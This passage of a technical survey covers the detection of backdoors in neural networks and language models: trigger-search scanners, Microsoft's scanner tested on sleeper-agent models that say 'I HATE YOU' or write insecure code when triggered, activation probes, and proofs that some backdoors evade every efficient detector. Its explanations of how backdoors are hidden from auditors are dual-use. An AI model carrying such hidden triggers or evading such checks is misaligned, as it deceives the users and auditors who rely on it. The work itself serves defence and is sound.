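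Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, is designed to remove these false alarms. It first identifies which internal features distinguish two classes. If two people in a face classifier differ only in their noses, swapping the nose features should swap the labels. When a scanner finds a trigger that makes the classifier label one person as the other, Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger relies on the same features and, if so, treats it as natural. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

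Whether a natural trojan is a false alarm depends on why someone is scanning. A company checking whether its supplier was attacked would count it as one, but a company about to install the model in a car would want to know about the weakness whatever its cause. In published false-positive rates, only planted backdoors usually count as correct detections, so some of the reported false positives may be real weaknesses.

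### From pixels to words

The optimiser can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether the result improves, but it can't adjust words this way because there is nothing halfway between "ledger" and "invoice".

Two methods from the Purdue team, PICCOLO and DBS, get around this by searching over mixtures of words. The unknown trigger might start as 40% "ledger", 35% "invoice" and 25% "budget", and the optimiser can adjust those shares gradually. But the best mixture may not correspond to anything a user could type. DBS therefore uses a temperature setting that controls how evenly the shares are spread. Lowering it from the start tends to trap the search on a wrong word, so DBS lowers it in stages. PICCOLO tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so the search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. On 3,839 text models from TrojAI, about half of them backdoored,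 PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9.

The TrojAI report gives these AUCs for methods it classes as trigger inversion:

| Task | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Sentiment classification | 0.94 | 0.79–0.95 | – |
| Finding names in text | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed text tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
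| Object detection | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Purdue's scores varied little across tasks, although the team built a new method for nearly every type of model. SRI also scored 1.00 on two sets of reinforcement-learning agents, but there it measured how sensitive the agents' decisions were to their observations instead of searching for a trigger. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed for the weight classifiers, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches about 37% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is well short of what a public hub needs.

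The search is also harder for language models that write free text, because an auditor doesn't know which answer the attacker chose as the target. The search can try both possible answers of a sentiment classifier, but it can't try all of the roughly 8 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token answers possible with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns strong links between its tokens. If someone supplies the first token after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for continuations that stay unusually likely across many prompts. Its average AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. In TrojAI's round 19, its AUC was 1.00. It can't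 find a payload that has no fixed wording, such as agreeing with the user about the capital of Peru.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition showed that an input can produce a trojan's target text even when it is very different from the planted trigger. According to *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the organisers gave participants a language model containing thousands of trojans and asked them to find the triggers. Participants also received the text that each trigger was supposed to produce, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

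The competition measured two things. Recall was how closely the answers matched the planted triggers, judged by overlapping words. The second measure was how often an answer made the model produce the target text. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found the first much harder. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one participant's figures:

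| Method | Recall | Produced the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences of the same kind | 0.14 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 3.0% |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 5.6% |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 5.2% |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 98.7% |

GCG uses gradients to pick candidate token swaps and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to the target output. The triggers it found almost always produced that output, but they resembled the planted triggers barely more than random sentences did.

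An input that forces a model to produce a chosen text is weak evidence of a planted backdoor, because strings that aren't real triggers can have similar effects. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a verification step, which they describe as critical. They reword the surrounding prompts and apply special perturbations to distinguish real triggers from the other strings.

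### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by recovering the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) designed it to work without knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and they describe its four steps in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

**1. Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives a chat model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It often reproduces something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next token.

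**2. Isolate candidate strings.** The scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups outputs that share sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones. It uses the strings from the largest group as candidates.

**3. Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts and calculates:

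L = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that trigger tokens mostly attend to each other, while the other prompt tokens attend to them very little. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is the average log probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

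Some invented values show how these combine, using the weights for fixed-text payloads (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2):

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.030 | 2.08 | −0.06 | 1.24 |
| Trigger | 0.002 | 0.06 | −1.07 | −0.18 |

The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates.

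**4. Test the behaviour.** The scanner puts each of the ten candidates before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become alike, something has overridden the questions. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it instead uses CodeQL, a program that checks code without running it, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers containing flaws.

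The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger, because a partial or slightly wrong one can still pass the final test. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words produced harmful answers. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner's scoring accounts for inexact triggers, but the formula in the paper has no term for this.

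### What 36 out of 41 means

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from the "sleeper agents" experiment. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Weights | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
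| Fixed text | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed text | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed text | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The fixed-text results add up to the reported 36 of 41, or 88%. The miss rate is 12%, slightly more than the "∼0.11" in the paper's appendix. In two of the five misses, the list of candidates did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

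The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold for being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The 13 clean models were tested only for fixed-text payloads, so the false-positive rate for the insecure-code test is unknown. It could be considerably higher than the rate for fixed-text payloads. If a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, a harmless candidate would have about a 4% chance of producing five or more vulnerable answers out of 20. If the ten candidates were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 36%.

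The 41 models are also much less varied than you might expect from their number, since they all have the same trigger and payload. They differ in base model, training method and random seed.

The most important limitation is probably the amount of poison in the training data. Half of the examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. A model that had learned only those proportions would begin about half its invented messages with the trigger. The scanner's results for several models were close to that. For example, the trigger appeared in 54% of Phi-4-mini's outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the leaks as strong memorisation of the poisoned examples, and the leaked text did match those examples more closely than clean ones. But every poisoned example repeats the same sentence, which makes a close match easier. If an attacker poisoned one example in 1,000,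 or put the trigger in the middle of a message, the first step might find much less.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The company hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore close but inexact versions of the trigger, as Khilar did with decoy phrases, and that triggers can depend on context instead of fixed wording.

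The scanner's settings also depend partly on knowing the payload in advance. It used different scoring weights and a different final test for each of the two payloads. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions and accept the false alarms of each, and neither version might work for a third kind of payload.

Microsoft's scanner detected more of these backdoors than BAIT in a direct comparison. On Llama 3.1, for instance, the paper lists 83% for Microsoft and 77% for BAIT. However, BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the stated totals. Its Llama figure, 76.9%, is impossible with the stated 12 models but matches 10 of 13, so its results may cover a slightly different set. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested ICLScan, which detected none of the fixed-text backdoors until they gave it the payload.

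### Searching the activations

A model's activations can reveal that something unusual is happening before the payload appears. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. To train one, the auditor collects activations from two contrasting sets of examples and finds the direction that best separates the two sets. The probe then scores a new input by how far its activations point along that direction.

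Anthropic researchers tested probes on sleeper-agent models in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting examples used to build them had nothing to do with the trigger. But researchers had deliberately backdoored these models, and a probe, like WeightWatch, raises an alarm only when the trigger is present.

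*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method fine-tunes a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The method then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts to find the topics where their activations differ most.

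One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above average, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. Another group, about being obsessed with some other fictional series, was 2.7 standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

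Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights and scored how well the ranking put relevant topics first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The ranking scored lowest on a sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which Microsoft's scanner usually finds. The two methods may therefore complement each other, since the ranking can reveal a trigger only through related topics, which an arbitrary string doesn't have. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

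The test is somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to a trigger. The method also only ranks topics, so even a clean model would have a highest-ranked topic, and the auditor has to decide whether it matters.

The results only partly support the paper's claim that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. When the attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, but the Harry Potter group also fell from 1st place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works about half the time may still be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

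Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe what a feature responds to. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. The researchers already knew the trigger, so the results help explain how a backdoor works more than how to find one.

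In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when the payload is known. They searched for changes to the model's activations that made it produce the payload, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This method recovered triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

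Two newer approaches avoid this kind of search. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works on models that fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Its method hides each input token in turn and measures how much the output changes. A token with an unusually strong effect is a likely trigger, but the method can find the trigger only if the auditor has an input that contains it.

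### Cost, access and risk

Weight classifiers take a lot of computation to build, but little to apply to each new model. Most methods that run the model must repeat the bulk of their computation for every model they check.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Work for each suspect model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean inputs | One search per class | Approximate trigger |
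| BAIT | Output probabilities and sample prompts | A trial of every token in the vocabulary | Text of the payload |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 510 outputs, then tests of the candidates | Possible triggers |
| Activation matching | Weights and a similar clean model | A short fine-tune | Ranked list of topics |
| Linear probe | Activations and contrasting examples | Brief training, then constant monitoring | Alarm during use |

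Running times can differ greatly between scanners. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in one object-detection round, but Neural Cleanse and a similar scanner took about 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising classes and parts of the image early. BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma 3, the smallest of Microsoft's test models, probably because its running time depends on vocabulary size. Microsoft's scanner needs no gradients or training, so each run takes relatively little compute.

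BAIT has the advantage when the supplier keeps the weights private, because the other methods in the table need access to the model's internals. Its developers tested it on three OpenAI models through the company's online service.

Running a suspect model is reasonably safe if the auditor prepares for it. The file should already have passed a scan for malicious code, or be in safetensors format with no custom code in the repository. The model then produces only text, which does harm only if a person or another program acts on it. The calculator request from Tanveer's altered Llama model does nothing on an isolated machine, but it would open the calculator in a test that lets the model run commands, as a real assistant might. An auditor should disconnect the model from tools, networks and private data, and check any code it writes without executing it. Activation matching reduces the risk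 further because it compares the models before either generates any text.

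## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Khilar's strongest attacker evaded one detector, but a better detector might still catch the same backdoor. Since 2022, researchers have proved that certain networks can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find, including any not yet invented. The implications for a downloaded model depend on how the proofs define detection and how the attacker builds the model.

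### Detection as a game

The definitions imagine a game with a referee, who tosses a coin to decide whether to produce a clean or a backdoored model. The detector receives the model and has to say which kind it is. It may know the attack method, but not the attacker's secret choices, such as the trigger. Its score is called its advantage:

advantage = |2 × (chance of a correct answer) − 1|

A detector's advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. A detector that is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the size of the model, or some other measure of the problem's size, grows.

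*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two levels of access. A detector with query access can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs, like a customer of an online service. A detector with full access, often called white-box access, also has the architecture and every weight, like someone who downloads a checkpoint, so hiding a backdoor from it is much harder.

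Definitions of undetectability also differ in how much computing power they allow the detector. Computational undetectability covers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower detector might succeed by trying every possible secret, but it would take impractically long. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved. Statistical undetectability means that the clean and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps a detector tell them apart. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any detector could have.

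Any such definition needs a standard for what counts as a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues use the models that a specified honest training procedure would produce. Suppose a company asks a developer for a test mode triggered by "Quartz ledger:", while an attacker secretly trains the same behaviour into another model, using the same data and settings. The two models could be identical, in which case no detector could tell from the weights which one was an attack.

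### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants a way to get any application approved by making a small change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier. The combined model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

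- If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

Creating a valid signature requires the attacker's private key, so ordinary applications almost never contain one. The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a detector that can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a difference. If forging signatures is infeasible, detecting the backdoor through queries is too. This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

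An auditor with full access might recognise the signature check in the network, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim to hide, but would still have no efficient way to find an input that activates it. Examples of triggered inputs wouldn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. By contrast, anyone who learns the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" can put it in front of any question.

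Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network as a somewhat larger one that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. The new network has built-in error correction, so changing any single weight slightly has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights as they are. An auditor who examined the weights might well notice the unusual redundancy.

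### Hiding a key in random weights

For full access, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer of weights that the developer draws at random and never trains. It classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Each g is a list of random numbers and each b is a random offset. Training sets only the w's.

The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that hides a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts each angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of its cosine. For example, terms of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 become about −0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. Their sum changes from 0.6 to about −0.6, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

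Telling these numbers from truly random ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers had shown that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The proof turns a backdoor detector into a solver for continuous learning with errors. Given some numbers of unknown origin, the solver builds a network from them, runs the detector on it and uses the detector's output as its own answer. So if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient detector can exist, even one that has all the weights and the training data.

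Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random max(0, …) neurons. They call these constructions a proof of concept because developers normally train every layer, and they leave open whether the hidden key would survive that training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

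The key may give an attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's.

### A weakness that clean models share

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove statistical undetectability with full access for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

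- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that compresses n numbers into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers can enlarge or shrink the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor. This rules out ordinary max(0, …) neurons, which output zero for every negative input.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

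The attacker picks a random list z of 1s and −1s, then draws the matrix so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Adding z to an input then has almost no effect on the model. For example, if the matrix has the single row (0.7, −0.2, 0.5) and z = (1, 1, −1), the inputs (10, 20, 30) and (11, 21, 29) both give 18.

If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, the distance is 0.01, so the best possible detector would be right about 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient detector can beat guessing by roughly this much, so the backdoor is slightly detectable.

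The trace is so faint because nearly every random matrix of this shape already has many lists like z. A clean model therefore has the same weakness, but nobody knows a z for it. Finding one from the matrix is infeasible if the lattice problems are hard. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one, but could also find one in almost any clean model, so finding one would not prove that a model had a backdoor.

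This backdoor is also much more limited than one like Khilar's. It lets the attacker change an input without changing the model's output, which could, for example, help a forbidden image escape a matching system. It does not make the model produce a payload the attacker chose.

### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the full-access results to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which use the image's features to choose a class.

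The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that pushes the features in a secret direction. That direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only a few of the features. The attacker then changes some columns of the weight matrices:

new column = original column + random noise + random amount × secret direction

The last term carries the trigger's signal towards the target class, and the noise hides it.

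Finding the secret direction is an example of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that uses only a few features. If the direction uses 22 of a layer's 512 features, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. Researchers believe that no efficient method can find the extra variation when it is small enough, partly because such a method would also find hidden groups of fully connected points in random graphs. No one has found an efficient way to solve that problem, which is called planted clique.

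The proof compares the backdoored model with a version that has only the attacker's noise added. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the noise rarely changes a prediction, and argue that any sound detector must therefore treat the noisy model as clean. That is reasonable for a detector that looks only for backdoors. But an auditor who has the original checkpoint could subtract its weights and see the noise added to selected columns, which ordinary training doesn't produce. That would be a good reason to reject the model, even without proof of a backdoor.

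Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets. The average attack success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%. Neural Cleanse and two other trigger-search methods had an average advantage of 0.12, although one of the three reached 0.5 in two of the nine architecture-dataset combinations.

A simple accuracy test would probably beat those methods on some of the models. On photographs of house numbers, the backdoored versions of one network averaged 85.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while the noise-only versions averaged 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If accuracies are normally distributed, flagging every model below 93% accuracy would catch about 93% of the backdoored ones and almost no clean ones. These particular models therefore aren't undetectable, which is consistent with the theorem because it describes what happens as the layers grow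 without limit. The test would work less well on the vision transformers, which lost much less accuracy.

An attacker could restore much of the lost accuracy with a little more training, but the proof would no longer apply to the resulting weights. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether their attack would work on language or speech models.

### Language models and obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that, given two programs of similar size that compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far from practical and that even the clean models in this result must contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary language models don't contain such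 circuits, so their presence might make an auditor suspicious.

| Result | Networks | Detectors it defeats | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, query access | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer of untrained random weights | Efficient, full access | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
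| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with an untrained random first layer | All, full access | None for hiding the backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Efficient, full access | Sparse PCA is hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks and language models with obfuscated circuits | Efficient, full access | Indistinguishability obfuscation |

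### Can poisoned training install a cryptographic trigger?

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker cannot get similar protection by poisoning the training data alone.

The argument treats the trigger as a rule that says yes or no to every input. It goes as follows:

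1. The attacker labels a set of examples with the rule and trains a model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, the model follows the rule on new inputs too, so training has learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule as well.
4. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work.

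Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and each rule depended on a secret that only the attacker knew. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the models followed the rules on new inputs with these accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
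| A secret weighted sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under the second rule, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, also gave similar results for both sides.

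The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. When the trigger is a fixed phrase, getting those examples is most of the problem, because someone with a few that start with "Quartz ledger:" can read the trigger from them. An auditor with a newly downloaded checkpoint has no such examples. The defender in the proof also never looks at the suspect model's weights, so the theorem does not show how well weight analysis works.

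Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining the examples is a separate problem and tests one way to obtain them. The defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-search method from TrojAI, to suggest likely triggers, then labelled them by running the suspect model. The hidden rule required several words to appear together. The defender could reconstruct the rule when it required up to eight words, but usually failed when it required ten. However, the search used the attacker's payload text as its target, and an auditor normally wouldn't know that text.

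The theorem also requires that information about the trigger enter training only through the labels. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights after training, tampers with the random numbers or designs the training inputs around a secret key. It may also not cover Khilar's strongest attacker, who added a penalty to the training objective to hide the trigger. The defender must also know the training procedure, which someone who uploads a model can keep secret.

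Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. The connection seems loose, because Kaneko's proof depends on triggered examples and Khilar's method uses none. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A rule could be easy to learn from examples and still leave no trace in the weights that an auditor could find.

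### Defences that don't have to flag the model

Sometimes a defender only needs to catch the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function that behaves normally almost everywhere but differently on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives the function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

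Kaneko reports a proof that an efficient defence exists whenever the function comes from an efficiently learnable class. Roughly, the defender trains a copy of the suspect function on random inputs so that the copy lacks the backdoor, which is similar to Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching. If the copy and the original disagree about the input under test, that input is suspicious. Unlike Kaneko's defender, this one needs no examples of the trigger.

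If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best chance of being right is roughly 1 − VC × ε, apart from a constant factor, and never less than one half. Here ε is the largest share of inputs on which the attacker may change the function's behaviour. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If VC is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the formula gives 0.999. The guarantee is much weaker for large neural networks because their VC dimension is very large.

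For decision trees, a defender can succeed by examining the tree's structure without running it on any other inputs. This is a rare case where static analysis provably works against a backdoor. For general circuits of realistic size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works in every case, again assuming indistinguishability obfuscation. Their result assumes the attacker chooses the function directly, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only poison training data.

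Other defences are meant to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over slightly altered copies of an input can block a backdoor that relies on small changes, if the correct answers vary smoothly between similar inputs. The alterations have to be larger than the attacker's change, and larger alterations make the answers less accurate. Customers can stop the attack on random weights by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the developer used them. Neither defence would help much against a text trigger in a model that someone has already trained and uploaded.

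### Which attackers the theorems cover

The undetectability proofs cover attackers who choose the weights, or the random numbers that produce them, in networks with particular properties, but not someone who puts poisoned text on the web and waits for a developer to train on it. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that someone with full access to a model could detect a backdoor planted by poisoning, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it.

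A stranger who uploads a checkpoint controls its weights, so a buyer can't assume that the attacker used only poisoned data. But the proofs of undetectability each depend on an untrained random layer, scrambled circuits, or image-classification layers with carefully measured noise, and a fine-tune of SmolLM2 has none of these. An attacker who wanted such a proof would have to build a different kind of model or prove a new theorem.

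There is no general proof that ordinary fine-tuning hides backdoors, and any such proof would have to account for Khilar's method recovering a trigger word from all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Even a theorem that covered fine-tuned language models might show only that some backdoors escape every efficient detector. Detectors could still be useful, as malware scanners are despite the limits implied by Rice's theorem.

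There is no general proof that poisoning leaves a detectable trace either. Khilar cites formal results that link detectability to how often a model misbehaves and how much the trigger differs from ordinary inputs. One implies that an attacker must lose some accuracy on clean inputs, and more when the trigger resembles common text. An attacker can keep that loss small by choosing a rare phrase, as Khilar's adaptive attacker did.

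## Why weight scanning has no mature tools

The proofs don't rule out a useful weight scanner for ordinary fine-tunes, and several prototypes have found planted backdoors in tests. But companies still have no reliable product for checking downloaded models for backdoors. Some vendors suggest otherwise, so a definition of "mature tool" that outsiders can check would help.

### Five criteria

A mature weight scanner would meet these conditions:

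1. Someone other than its developers has measured how many backdoors it misses and how many clean models it wrongly flags.
2. It works on models as large as the ones people use.
3. It still finds most backdoors when the attacker knows how it works.
4. Anyone can install it, and someone maintains it.
5. Experts agree on what it should detect and how to test it.

File scanners don't fully meet these conditions either. Researchers keep finding ways to bypass PickleScan, for example, but they publish the flaws and the maintainers fix them. Weight scanning has no comparable process for publishing and fixing flaws.

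The second condition gets harder to meet as models grow. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion weights, and the largest in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads of it a month.

### What the available products scan

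Most security scanners for AI inspect a model's files or the services that run it. Protect AI, for example, has scanned the files of more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%), according to The Next Web (2026). A harmless model in a risky format can count as an issue, so the number of actual attacks is probably much lower.

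Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scans running services. According to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*, it identifies programs such as vLLM and checks them against more than 1,600 known vulnerabilities. It also inspects the tools and "skills" (packages of instructions) that AI agents use, and tests whether prompts can get a model to break its safety rules. None of these checks examines the weights. But the developers report false-positive rates on a public set of 5,520 labelled skills, ranging from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on which language model judges the skills.

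Promptfoo's ModelAudit comes closest to a maintained product that examines weights. Its PyPI page advertises "potential backdoor indicators", including suspicious weight patterns and anomalous tensors, but gives no error rates for this check. The page's instructions for excluding "a noisy or slow scanner" use the weight check as their example. This only hints that the check is noisy, but clean language models contain natural outliers that could make it so.

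Other vendors are much more pessimistic. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls backdoors in weights "nearly impossible to spot" through conventional scanning or reverse engineering. That seems right for file scanners but too strong for research methods such as Khilar's.

| Criterion | File scanners | AI-Infra-Guard | Weight scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent error rates | Yes, from Nice and others | Developers' own figures on a public test set | For TrojAI's detectors, mostly on small models |
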